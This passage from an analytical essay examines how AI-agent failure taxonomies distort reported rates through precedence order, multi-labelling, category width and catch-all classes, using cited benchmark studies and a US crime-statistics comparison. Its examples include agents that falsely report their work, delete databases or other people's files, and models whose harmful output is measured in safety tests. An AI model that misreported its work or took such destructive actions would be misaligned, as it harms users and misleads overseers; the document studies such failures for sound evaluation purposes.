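| Never requested | No action attempted; the agent approached no source of a missing fact | 12 |
| Requested but not obtained | No action attempted; it approached at least one source but still lacked a fact | 72 |
| Obtained but not delivered | No action attempted, although it had every fact | 10 |
| Delivered but incorrect | It attempted an action, but not all the right ones, or it did something extra | 19 |
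| Correct but unconfirmed | It took the right actions and the task still failed | 5 |

Every failure fits exactly one row. The rules are also easy to reproduce, since no judge has to interpret the transcript.

However, an agent can fail to get different facts for different reasons. In 53 of the 72 "requested but not obtained" failures, it lacked facts from both the staff and the customer. The simulated customer was set up to release any fact the agent asked for, and Hsu and Lu found no failure caused by the customer withholding one. The agent therefore apparently never asked for some of the customer's facts in those 53 runs. "Never requested" would describe that part of the failure better, but a run is labeled "requested but not obtained" if the agent approached any relevant source even once.

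Guesses create a similar problem. An agent that doesn't know the customer's new address could make one up and submit the change. Under the stated rules, this run counts as "delivered but incorrect" because the agent attempted an action, even though it never obtained the address.

The labels also don't show who was at fault. A fact may be missing because the agent asked a poor question or because the simulated staff member gave a poor answer. Hsu and Lu could not tell these two causes apart, so they describe the labels as a record of where runs stopped, not why.

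### Fixed lists and human judgement

Prejzner's fixed list from the first section is the simplest kind of precedence rule. Anyone can apply it the same way, but the order stays the same whatever caused the failure. If a badly formatted tool call led to the wrong number, the failure still counts as arithmetic.

A human annotator can take such causes into account. In *Repair or Resample?*, annotators chose the primary category without a ranking. Three annotators independently labelled each of 536 failures. A fourth then reviewed the evidence and their labels, made the final decision, and could overrule all three.

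The three annotators' agreement on the primary category was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. That is well above chance, but the primary label for a fair number of failures still depended on who chose it. The fourth annotator changed the set of categories as well as the ranking. In 113 of the 536 failures (21.1%), the fourth annotator dropped a category that at least one of the first three had marked or added one that none of them had.

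When the paper compares repair methods, it groups the failures by primary category. The largest group, with 203 failures, contains cases where the system carried on despite an unresolved problem such as a tool error. The smallest, with 69, contains repeated actions that made no progress. If another team found a different split in its own system, it would have trouble telling whether the system failed in other ways or its annotators judged differently which fault matters most. A written priority list removes the second possibility, at least if annotators agree on which faults are present.

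### Keeping every label

Multi-label schemes avoid the choice of a primary fault, but the reported rates depend more on the denominator. In the invented set, harmful actions occur in 40% of failures but make up only 28.6% of labels (80/280, leaving out the ten failures without a flag). UniACE reports shares of labels.

A fault's share of labels can also fall when the fault is as frequent as before. Suppose the judge also starts to flag wasted steps and finds them in 120 of the failures. The total rises from 280 labels to 400, and the share for harmful actions drops to 20%, even though the agent still took harmful actions in the same 80 runs.

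Counting labels instead of tasks can change which category ranks first. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can diagnose faults in telecom networks. The answer key for its 126 diagnostic tasks lists 214 faults. Interface shutdowns are the most common, with 60 entries (28.0%), but these come from only 28 tasks because one task can involve several shut-down interfaces. Security policies that wrongly block a user have 41 entries, each from a different task, so they occur in 32.5% of tasks, compared with 22.2% for shutdowns. These are faults in the test material, not errors by the agents, but the same arithmetic applies to any breakdown in which one case can contribute several entries.

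Li and colleagues, for example, split each GitHub bug report or proposed code change they collected into episodes with one fault each, so that every episode has a single label and the other faults aren't discarded. They got 1,196 episodes from 467 reports and proposals, 301 of which produced more than one episode. Failures of external tools and interfaces account for 315 episodes, or 26.3%. The share of reports and proposals that mention such a failure could be as high as 67% if each of those 315 episodes came from a different report or proposal, or much lower if many came from the same few.

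Evaluators can also score different aspects of the same answer separately. In CTBench, an agent has to say where a fault is and what kind it is. The Codex agent with GPT-5.5 gave a completely correct diagnosis in 47.6% of tasks. Its average overlap with the answer key was 64.0% for the location and 74.7% for the kind of fault. An agent that finds the right kind of fault on the wrong device loses credit for location only, so evaluators using these scores don't have to decide which error was the main one.

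### What a precedence rule is good for

One good reason to rank categories anyway is severity. If tool errors came first, a run in which a malformed command deleted a customer's records would count as a tool error. A safety team that wants every harmful run in one place can reasonably give harm priority, as SABER does.

Separate flags can also give too much weight to symptoms. If one bad retrieval leads to a wrong calculation, a broken rule and a false report, a multi-label scheme records four faults. A developer deciding what to fix may find it more useful to see only the bad retrieval.

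A well-chosen label can also help developers find the right repair. Li and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call. If the agent invented an argument, the developer should look at the agent. If the request was valid but the external service was down, changing the agent's reasoning won't bring the service back. They inspected 50 episodes from the largest group in their data and found 17 with a visible fix. Ten of the 17 failures had an external cause, and developers fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were attributed to the agent, and developers fixed four of those in the agent itself. The sample is small, and the evidence for the labels included descriptions of fixes where available, so the labels may match the fixes partly because they were based on them.

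Two studies that used their failure categories to guide fixes give some further support. Song and colleagues tied all but one of their failure types to a change in the agent's environment, such as having the software check the airline's rules instead of leaving this to the model. These changes raised average success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% without modifying the agent. In *Repair or Resample?*, a method that intervened at a suspicious point with instructions matched to the category of fault repaired 20.2% of failures, compared with 6.9% for rerunning the whole task up to three times. The experiment did not separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of where the method intervened. Both studies suggest that diagnosing a fault helps to repair it, but they don't establish that one label per failure works better than several.

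A consistent rule for primary labels can also reveal useful contrasts. Feng and colleagues found that disagreement between components about shared data was the primary cause of 35 of the 108 failures on tasks that no model solved, but only 4 of the 155 failures on tasks that at least one model solved. The labels for the unsolved tasks rest on weaker evidence, however, because there was no successful run to compare those failures with.

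The number of failures given a label still does not measure how common that fault is. In the invented set, 25% of failures are labelled as tool errors because they contain a tool error and nothing more serious, but 55% contain a tool error. Li and colleagues warn against reading their label frequencies as prevalence. Their labels mark the primary stage and capability without ruling out others, and they did not estimate how many failures involved several.

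The labels are also unreliable for predicting how many failures a repair will prevent. Suppose the developer of the invented agent stops every harmful action. The table at the start of this section has 80 failures under that label, but only 30 of them have no other fault. The other 50 runs will still fail if their remaining faults are independent of the harmful actions, but the repair could prevent all 80 failures if the harmful actions caused all the other faults.

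In the independent case, total failures would fall from 200 to 170 in the next evaluation. But failures labelled as false reports would rise from 60 to 90, and those labelled as tool errors from 50 to 70, because the harmful actions that used to outrank them would be gone. The developer might conclude that the repair had made the agent less honest and worse at using its tools. The any-evidence counts would stay the same, at 90 for false reports and 110 for tool errors.

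## How the order of the tests changes the reported rates

Under a precedence rule, each category's reported rate depends on which categories rank above it. A short formula gives the size of the effect, and two 2026 studies measured it on real failures.

### The formula and its limits

Suppose each failure gets the first category in a fixed order whose flag is present. The reported rate of the category in position j is

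reported rate = P(flag j is present and flags 1 to j − 1 are absent)

The category in first place has nothing above it, so its reported rate is its any-evidence rate. The category in last place gets only the failures with no other flag, so its reported rate is its exclusive rate. In any other position, the figure lies between these limits:

exclusive rate ≤ reported rate ≤ any-evidence rate

A category's reported rate is highest when it is tested first and lowest when it is tested last. The difference between the two rates is the share of runs in which the category appears with at least one other fault. A category that never appears with another has the same rate in every order.

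In the invented set of 1,000 runs, 80 contain a harmful action (H), and 30 of those contain no other fault. The labels of the other 50 depend on the order of the tests. The same is true of 60 of the 90 runs with a false report (D) and 60 of the 110 runs with a tool or format error (T). The table shows how many failures each category gets under each of the six orders.

| Order of the tests | Harmful action | False report | Tool or format error |
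|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H, D, T | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| H, T, D | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| D, H, T | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| D, T, H | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| T, H, D | 50 | 30 | 110 |
| T, D, H | 30 | 50 | 110 |
| **Range** | **30–80** | **30–90** | **50–110** |

Harmful actions range from 3.0% to 8.0% of all runs, the same two figures calculated from these data in the first section. In every order, the category tested first has the largest count, although in one case it ties for the largest. Three teams with the same runs, judge and flags could therefore name three different main problems. This difference doesn't show in the overall failure rate, because the order only moves failures between categories. The three counts always add up to 190, and the ten failures with no flag stay in the catch-all class.

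Swapping two neighbouring categories relabels only the failures that have both flags and no higher-ranked one. In the first row, moving false reports ahead of harmful actions relabels 30 failures, of which 20 have only those two flags and ten have all three. Reversing the whole order relabels every failure with two or more flags (80 of the 200 in the invented set), because the highest-ranked flag in each becomes the lowest.

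### Trends that depend on the order

In the example at the end of the previous section, the developer's repair stopped every harmful action but left the other faults unchanged. The next table shows the reported counts before and after the repair for each test order.

| Order of the tests | False reports | Tool or format errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| H, D, T | 60 → 90 | 50 → 70 |
| H, T, D | 30 → 50 | 80 → 110 |
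| D, H, T | 90 → 90 | 50 → 70 |
| D, T, H | 90 → 90 | 70 → 70 |
| T, H, D | 30 → 50 | 110 → 110 |
| T, D, H | 50 → 50 | 110 → 110 |

Reducing an agent's harmful actions raises another category's count only if harmful actions ranked above that category. If they ranked last, the repair changes no other count. Evaluators who kept the flags can therefore easily detect the false trend by recounting both versions of the agent with the improved category ranked last.

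The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the agent becomes more dangerous, and 30 of the 50 runs that had only a tool error now also contain a harmful action. Under the order H, D, T, the reported number of harmful actions rises from 80 to 110, and the reported number of tool errors falls from 50 to 20. The agent would seem to have become better at using its tools, although the same 110 runs still contain a tool error.

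The order of the tests can also distort comparisons between systems. A second agent might also make tool errors in 110 of 1,000 runs, but never in the same run as another fault. Under H, D, T, it would have 110 reported tool errors, while the original agent would have 50.

### Six orders for the same mathematics errors

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried every order of the tests on real failures. Twelve language models attempted 22 school-level word problems in 11 languages. The problems came from only eight underlying structures, with different numbers filled in. Of the 2,316 usable records, 1,546 were failures.

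One model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged all the transcripts. For each of three faults it either quoted evidence from the transcript or wrote "none":

- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that carries through the rest.
- **Format Instability:** the answer breaks a required format. This applied to only one group of problems.

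Failures with no evidence for any of these went into a catch-all class called Mismodeling. The classifier checked for Collapse first, and Collapse came out as the most common failure in all 12 models.

Of the 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category. Of these, 761 had evidence for Collapse and Drift only. Across the six possible orders of the tests, Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures and Drift for 14.9% to 64.7%. Each was the most common category in three of the six orders. Mismodeling stayed at 8.5% in every order because it has no test of its own and includes only failures that match none of the tests.

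In the formula, Collapse has an any-evidence share of 76.4% and an exclusive share of 26.4%. The 50-point difference comes from cases that show evidence of both Collapse and another category, nearly always Drift.

When Beesetty moved Drift ahead of Collapse and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common category for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, where only 10.9% of failures fit more than one category. Its failures may have been easier to classify, or it may have judged its own work more favourably, since it was also the judge. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

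Beesetty concludes that calling Collapse the dominant failure is close to restating that the classifier tested Collapse first. That seems a little too strong. When a category is tested first, its share includes every failure with any evidence of it, so the published results for the two orders can be compared directly. Collapse is still more common than Drift, at 76.4% of failures against 64.7%, and it leads in 11 of the 12 models. The exception is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 77.4% of failures had evidence of Drift and 50.0% had evidence of Collapse, so for that model the original order ranked the less common fault first.

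The original order mainly exaggerated Collapse's lead over Drift. The lead is about 60 percentage points when Collapse is tested first, but about 12 points when each category's share includes every case with any evidence of it. Both figures depend on the judge's evidence being correct, and native speakers who read a sample of the transcripts often disagreed with the judge about Collapse.

The order can also change which of two models seems more prone to a fault, because failures overlap much more in some models than in others. In Neural-Chat-7b, the least accurate model, 72.3% of failures fit several categories. When Collapse was tested first, it accounted for 90.2% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. When Drift was tested first, Collapse accounted for at most 26.1% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures but 51.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

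Four of the 12 models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and produced almost half the failures. Excluding these models lowers the share of failures that fit several categories from 50.1% to 38.7%, which is still large.

### Reversing the rules in the Polish tool-use study

Prejzner checks for a wrong final answer first, then formatting faults, then "tool fixation" (missing answers and misplaced tool calls). The study applies this order to three models, each compressed to six levels of precision, from 8 bits per weight down to 2. One of them, Llama-PLLuM-8B, failed 140 of its 150 runs on the 25 classified tasks.

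Only 39 of those 140 failures match exactly one rule. Prejzner calculates that reversing the order would relabel the other 101, or 72% of the total. Readers can use the published counts of overlapping faults to work out which categories those failures would move to.

| Category | Label under the published order | Label under the reverse order | Any evidence | No other fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
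| Wrong final answer | 130 | 35 | 130 | 35 |
| Formatting fault | 6 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Tool fixation | 4 | 100 | 100 | 4 |

A developer who saw only the published labels would try to improve the model's arithmetic, but would work on how it calls tools if the tests were applied in the reverse order. Both faults are present in 90 of the 140 failures, and the labels don't show whether one caused the other.

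In the results for a second model, Bielik-Minitron-7B, one trend depends on the order of the tests. The third column of the next table gives the published labels. The last two columns count all failures with the relevant evidence, again worked out from the published overlaps.

| Bits per weight | Failures | Labelled tool fixation | Any evidence of tool fixation | Any formatting fault |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
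| 8 | 21 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| 6 | 21 | 0 | 17 | 19 |
| 5 | 21 | 2 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 21 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 20 | 14 |

Evidence of tool fixation was slightly more common at 8 bits (20 of 21 failures) than at 3 bits (18 of 20), but the label was rare until compression reached 3 bits, where it accounted for more than half of the failures. The label became more frequent at 3 bits largely because fewer failures had a formatting fault or a wrong answer, which take precedence over tool fixation.

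The 3-bit labels are still good evidence of how the model fails at 3 bits, though they are poor evidence that it had few such faults at 8 bits. Prejzner considers these labels among the most trustworthy, because 13 of those 20 failures fit only one category. The model's behaviour also supports them, since in the full set of 67 tasks it used up all the allowed steps in 27 of its 36 failures at 3 bits.

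Much of the overlap at 8 bits arose because the model often wrote a tool's name in the wrong field of its request. The program rejected the request as badly formatted, so the tool never ran and the required call was missing from the sequence. This one mistake produced both a formatting tag and a fixation tag. Ranking formatting first happens to give the right diagnosis here, but the rule would assign the same label if the two faults were unrelated.

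Prejzner therefore avoids the labels where they are least reliable. He describes PLLuM using counts of individual tags, which don't depend on the order of the tests. For the two Bielik models at 2 bits, he compares the length of failed runs instead. The median failed run took four steps in the 7B model and one step in the larger 11B model, which usually answered before calling any tool.

### Overlap in other agent studies

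The annotators' category marks in *Repair or Resample?* show how a fixed order would have affected the reported rates. Annotators made 1,482 marks across four categories for the 536 failures, an average of 2.77 per failure. The most common primary category, carrying on despite an unresolved problem, was primary in 203 failures and marked in 289. Another was primary in only 139 failures but marked in 466.

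Even the least common of the four categories is marked in 288 failures (53.7%), so whichever category came first in a fixed order would account for more than half of all failures.

Some taxonomies are less sensitive to the order of their tests. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, study agents that search a collection of Wikipedia-style texts, open the passages that look relevant and answer a question. Their rule first checks whether the agent answered without reading enough evidence, then whether it read at least one relevant passage and still got the answer wrong. Only 11.2% to 13.1% of the 3,807 wrong answers meet both conditions, depending on which software picks out the names in the text.

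At least 46.5% of the wrong answers involve insufficient reading without an error after reading, and at most 21.4% involve only an error after reading. Swapping the order of the tests would change the categories' shares by 11 to 13 percentage points, but insufficient reading would remain much more common. The overlap is small partly because the categories describe successive stages of the task. An answer can still have both faults if the agent reads one relevant passage but misses the others it needed. One of the three question sets has incomplete notes on which passages are relevant, so the overlap may be larger than it appears.

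### What is known about safety benchmarks

Beesetty's and Prejzner's studies cover reasoning in school mathematics and tool use for weather queries and similar requests, not safety. The formula applies to any single-label scheme with a fixed order, but the size of the effect depends on how often the categories co-occur. Harmful actions may overlap with other faults more or less often than the errors in these studies do.

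No published study appears to have run every order of the tests on a safety benchmark, but researchers have tested other choices. For example, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varies the wording of the judge's instructions. Across 12 judge prompts applied to the same responses, the share of responses to copyright requests judged harmful moved by 39.6 percentage points. The safest and least safe of the six tested models almost always kept their ranks, while those in the middle sometimes switched.

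The counts from the SABER coding benchmark allow a partial test. SABER checks for harm before checking how the run ended, so its 64.6% harm rate is an any-evidence rate, which the order of the later questions cannot change. If the judge had first checked whether the agent got stuck, the 2,043 runs in which the agent did damage without finishing or stopping on safety grounds would count as "incapable".

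| Figure | Harm checked first | Getting stuck checked first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs labelled harmful | 6,015 | 3,972 |
| Share of all runs | 64.6% | 42.7% |
| Main metric, leaving out "incapable" runs | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Runs labelled "incapable" | 1,162 | 3,205 |

The second order is a poor choice for a headline safety rate, because a deleted database is harmful whether or not the agent finished its task. But a benchmark built to measure competence might well check for completion first and report harm only as one type of completed run. Its harm rate would then look much lower than SABER's for the same behaviour.

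### Why the same rule barely changes US crime figures

Police statistics in the United States used a precedence rule for decades. From 1930, police forces sent the FBI monthly totals for a short list of serious crimes. Under the hierarchy rule, an incident with several offences counted only as the most serious one. The order was murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft without force or a break-in) and motor vehicle theft. An incident with a murder, a robbery and a stolen car therefore added only one murder to the totals.

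The FBI has been replacing this system with one that records up to ten offences per incident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025), the old format was due to end in January 2021, but the FBI kept accepting it for 2022 and 2023 because many agencies had not switched.

Some police chiefs feared that the new system would make crime appear to rise. The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015) tested this by counting the same 2014 incidents with and without the hierarchy rule. Dropping the rule raised the larceny count by 2.6% and the total for the seven ranked offences by 2.1%. The murder count did not change, as the formula predicts for the category ranked first.

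Of 4.76 million incidents, 10.6% involved more than one offence, but the old ranking rule affected only 1.1%. This is because the new system covers 49 types of offence, and most of them were not in the old ranking. For instance, a theft combined with a drug offence still counted as a theft under the old rule.

The next table compares these figures with the invented set and the two AI studies. The last column shows how much the number of labels would grow if every fault were counted.

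| Data | Cases whose label depends on the order | Rise in total labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| US crime incidents, 2014 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Invented set of failures | 40% | 47% |
| Beesetty, 12 models | 50.1% | about 55% |
| Prejzner, Llama-PLLuM-8B | 72% | 82% |

The FBI's definitions explain part of the difference because they remove a lot of overlap before any ranking applies. They treat assault as part of robbery and theft as part of burglary, so a robbery usually doesn't produce a separate assault record, even under the new system.

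In 2000, Rantala of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared crime rates in nine states with and without the hierarchy rule. Larceny rates were 3.4% higher on average without the rule. In three of the states they were 19.1% higher, because agencies there often recorded a theft alongside a burglary, contrary to FBI instructions. Those three states had 17% of the larcenies but 80% of the incidents that combined burglary and larceny.

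The AI taxonomies have no comparable rule for deciding when one fault is part of another. When a model notices a condition and later ignores it, the mistake fits the definition of Collapse. It also fits the definition of Drift if the earlier steps were correct and the mistake spoils the rest of the solution. The formatting defect in the Polish study likewise led to two tags for one mistake.

Small overlaps also limit the false trend described above in crime data. The 2014 data contain 75,581 robberies, and the hierarchy rule left only 382 of them uncounted because the same incident included a murder or rape. Even if all murders and rapes stopped, reported robberies would rise by only about half a percent. The FBI can therefore reapply the old rule to new data when it calculates long-term trends, keeping the counting method constant with little distortion.

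However, averages can hide large effects on small counts. In Rantala's example, a jurisdiction has two robberies in a year, one committed along with a murder. It reports one robbery under the hierarchy rule and two without it, an increase of 100%. Many breakdowns of AI failures include categories with counts this small.

The order at the bottom of the crime hierarchy differs between sources. The FBI study lists larceny above motor vehicle theft, while Rantala reverses them and notes that some agencies had ranked larceny higher by mistake. Of the incidents from 1996 that Rantala examined, 1,116 involved both offences and nothing more serious. Ranking larceny first would lower the count of motor vehicle thefts by 2.8% but raise the count of larcenies by only 0.3%, because larceny is much more common.

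The minimum overlap between two categories also depends on how common they are. If one fault occurs in a share a of failures and another in a share b, at least a + b − 1 of the failures must have both. Larceny occurred in 35% of the 2014 incidents and burglary in 12%, so the two might not have overlapped at all. Collapse and Drift occurred in 76.4% and 64.7% of failures, so they had to overlap in at least 41.1% of failures, and no order could have let both keep most of their cases.

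## How broad categories and catch-all classes change the picture

Counting every fault in a run removes the effect of test order, but the results still depend on how wide the categories are. In the invented set of 1,000 runs, tool or format errors are the most common fault, with 110 cases, ahead of 90 false reports and 80 harmful actions. If the evaluators split the tool category into 60 parsing errors and 50 wrong tool calls, with no run in both, false reports become the most common fault even though the runs are the same.

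Merging has the opposite effect. If the evaluators combine harmful actions and false reports into one category called "misconduct", it leads with 140 cases. The total isn't 170, because 30 runs contain both faults and count only once:

cases in the merged category = cases of A + cases of B − cases with both

Readers therefore can't merge two any-evidence rates unless the evaluators also publish the overlap. They can add single-label counts, but the sum depends on the order of the tests. For example, the sum is 110 instead of 140 under the order H, T, D.

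### Eight categories or several hundred

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a short fixed list of categories with groups that a program built from the failures. They tested 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. For each failed run, another language model described the mistakes, the conditions in which they arose and what the agent should have done. The program then grouped mistakes with similar descriptions.

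Both methods sorted the same 961 failures. The largest of the eight fixed categories, "incomplete", holds 264 of them (27.5%), while the program's largest group holds only 11. The 264 "incomplete" failures are spread across 163 of the program's groups. Some of these agents kept planning an action they never took, while others stopped before delivering a file, and these problems call for different repairs.

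The program's groups also depend on its settings. One setting controls how much more the members of a group must resemble each other than they resemble failures outside it. Without this requirement, the program produced 23 groups, one of which held 650 failures, or 68% of the total. At the strictest setting, it produced 665 groups, only 38 of which contained more than one failure.

Some of these settings are better than others. Huang and colleagues held back a quarter of the failures and checked whether the group descriptions fitted them. A language model confirmed 91.8% of the matches at an intermediate setting with 505 groups, compared with 78.0% without the requirement. But 381 of the 505 groups contain only one failure, so they are little help in identifying common problems.

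Category width also affects whether different agents seem to fail in the same way. In a set of 1,244 failures, a looser setting produced 27 groups that included more than one agent, and a stricter setting produced 13. The strictest setting, tried only on the smaller set of 961 failures, produced none.

None of these shares estimates how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers built new tasks to provoke mistakes they had already seen, and one run can contribute several failures.

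### Choosing the resolution

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish four things that error analyses often confuse:

1. the individual failures that researchers observe
2. the categories that researchers choose for sorting them
3. the underlying failure modes, which nobody observes directly
4. the interventions that fix them

The number of categories in a published taxonomy depends on how finely the researchers chose to divide failures. Arbuzov and colleagues treat the categories as a rough proxy for the underlying failure modes and note that nobody has independently measured how closely the two match.

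*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ErrorMap, a method for building a taxonomy, and ErrorAtlas, the list of 17 error types it produced from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model finds the first major error in each wrong answer and gives it a short label. It then sorts the labels into broad categories, which it can divide further, and the researchers decide when to stop dividing. The method produced only five categories when they applied it to a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

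How broad a category should be depends on what it is for. ErrorAtlas lists computation, counting and unit conversion as separate errors. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting the model run Python code can reduce all three, so a developer considering that fix would want their combined total.

Someone studying what a benchmark measures would want to separate reasoning errors from other kinds. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning or specialist knowledge, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning. Many of these were miscalculations, miscounts or missing parts of the answer. Grouping all the errors under "reasoning errors" would have hidden this.

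A category can also be so broad that nearly every failure belongs to it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of language models that debate a question before answering. Failures to recover from a mistake appeared in 94% of unsuccessful debates, but also in 37% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.6. A narrower label, for debates that stuck with a wrong framing of the question, appeared in 60% of unsuccessful debates and 8% of successful ones, a ratio of 7.5, so it separates the two groups much better.

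### What "non-harmful" can include

In safety tests, the merged categories that matter most are often the ones counted as successes. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and images on 6,802 risky scenarios. Three language models scored the responses, giving 0 to a refusal, 1 to a harmless output, and 2 or 3 to a harmful output, depending on its severity. The paper's "non-harmful" rate combines refusals with harmless outputs.

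The table gives results for a test in which the model sees an instruction as a picture of text and has to reply in writing.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average risk score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Show-o | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5% | 0.42 |
| Show-o2 | 13.2% | 1.21 |

Show-o has the lowest attack success rate, but its average score of 1.00 means it almost always produced harmless output instead of refusing. GPT-5 averaged 0.42, and since only refusals score 0, it must have refused at least 58% of the requests.

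Show-o probably couldn't read the instructions in the pictures. When it received them as ordinary text, its attack success rate was 15.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models can look safer on complex tasks because they don't understand the instructions. Show-o2, the more capable successor to Show-o, produced harmful output more often in both formats, reaching 54.1% on ordinary text. Show-o2 also uses a different underlying language model, so better reading may not explain the whole increase.

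Refusals can also have different causes. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models 346 harmful questions and gave them different sets of documents. Given unrelated documents, the models often replied that the documents did not contain the answer. This is a refusal, but it doesn't show that the model would withhold the answer if the documents contained it. Ministral-3-8B gave the harmful information in 0.9% of cases with unrelated documents and in 90.7% when a document contained the answer.

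### Where the unresolved cases go

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with replies they can't classify. Suppose they send an assistant 100 harmless requests to measure how often it refuses unnecessarily. It refuses 6 and answers 74, and a length limit cuts off the other 20 replies before the judge can tell whether they are refusals or answers.

| Treatment of the 20 unfinished replies | Calculation | False-refusal rate |
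|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as answers | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Leave them out | 6 / 80 | 7.5% |
| Count them as refusals | 26 / 100 | 26% |

In general, if n is the number of cases, f the number of known failures and u the number of unresolved cases, then

f / n ≤ failure rate ≤ (f + u) / n

The gap between these bounds is u / n, which is 20 percentage points here. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives f / (n − u), which always lies between the bounds. This estimate is correct only if the unresolved cases fail as often as the others, which seems unlikely here. Refusals tend to be short, so most replies long enough to hit the limit are probably answers, and the true rate is probably closer to 6% than to 26%.

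The bounds can also show that a comparison is undecided. A second assistant that refuses 10 of the 100 requests and answers the other 90 has a rate of exactly 10%. The first assistant could be better or worse, depending on its unfinished replies.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) provides an extreme real case. Dahir gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, and the judge labelled each response as refused, complied or unclear. None of the English responses were unclear, but most of the Somali ones were. The last three columns below show the share of Somali requests each model complied with under the same three treatments.

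| Model | Refused | Complied | Unclear | Lower bound | "Unclear" left out | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aya-23-8B | 5 | 4 | 91 | 4% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 12 | 81 | 12% | 63% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25 | 4 | 71 | 4% | 14% | 75% |

The treatment of the catch-all class changes the ranking. Gemma is the second worst of the four models by the lower bound and the best by the upper bound. Aya complied with fewer requests in Somali (4) than in English (17), even though its refusals fell from 83 in English to 5 in Somali, which on its own would suggest that its safeguards had failed.

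Most of the unclear responses were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests. Llama stayed on topic in 6% of its replies and Qwen in none, so these models often failed to produce useful Somali at all. The upper bounds are therefore far too high as estimates of harmful help. Dahir argues that counting the unclear responses as safe would also be wrong, since the models did not clearly refuse.

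Evaluators can calculate such bounds only if they record which cases are unresolved. Dahir limited replies to 512 tokens (short pieces of text) but did not record which ones reached that limit, so the number of cut-off replies is unknown.

### When the judge returns no label

Sometimes the response is clear but the judge fails to classify it. Dahir's judge, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to classify 34 of the 800 responses because of its own safeguards. Dahir, who had also checked the Somali translations, labelled these by hand. Fourteen were refusals, 17 were unclear, and in three a model had complied with a harmful request in Somali.

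The judges found only 30 such cases in the whole study, counting Dahir's own labels. Filing the 34 declined responses under "unclear" would have hidden a tenth of those cases. The numbers are small, but this kind of gap is a plausible concern because a judge with safeguards may be most likely to decline the responses that matter most to a safety test.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model sort 4,065 refusals by reason, with categories for safety, lack of information and "other". The model returned no label for 4% of them, about 160, and the researchers counted these as "other". When they reviewed the responses in that class, most appeared to be safety refusals. Some said both that the documents lacked the answer and that the request was unethical. The reported number of safety refusals is therefore probably too low.

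A second judge in the same study checked whether each response conveyed the harmful information. It returned no label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted these as not conveying it, which gives the lower bound for each rate. The missing labels make little difference to a rate of 90.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate with unrelated documents was only 0.3%. If the missing labels were spread evenly, the upper bound for that rate would be about 5%. The paper does not report how they were spread.

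### Large and empty "other" classes

A large "other" class often means that the taxonomy is out of date. Researchers write categories for the failures they know, and new models or tasks then produce failures that don't fit them. Vague definitions, poor transcripts and missing labels can also make the class large, so growth from one test to the next is stronger evidence of an outdated taxonomy than size alone.

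Pitre and colleagues started with six broad categories for failed debates and had a language model attach short descriptions to each debate. To improve the taxonomy, they grouped the descriptions that did not fit it and turned coherent groups into new labels. They then tested the result by asking annotators to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors the annotators described, 98.1% fitted one of the broad categories and 93.4% fitted a narrower label. Broad categories leave fewer errors unclassified, but partly because they are less specific.

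An empty "other" class does not prove that the categories fit. MMLU-Pro analysed GPT-4o's errors by hand and classed 10% of them as "other". ErrorMap's five categories for the same benchmark include no such class, so every error had to go into one of the five. Those categories may describe the errors that would otherwise be "other" well, or the language model that sorted them may have forced them into the nearest category.

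For ErrorAtlas, a language model tried to place 7,049 errors in the taxonomy and could use "other" if nothing fitted. It used "other" once and marked another 48 errors as too hard to analyse. The published list of 17 categories leaves out some rare or uninformative ones. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues counted errors in those as gaps too, and put the list's coverage at 95.2%.

They also had a second model choose between each error's assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test can reveal gross mistakes, but it is weak evidence that errors weren't forced into categories that fit them badly, because a poor match can still be better than a random one. Asking people to describe errors before they see the categories, as Pitre and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

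Evaluators are more likely to force failures into ill-fitting categories when they use a list of error types for a new purpose. None of the 17 types in ErrorAtlas describes an agent that completes its task but deletes other people's files in the process. A safety team using the list might file this under "tool/API usage error", leaving the "other" class empty.

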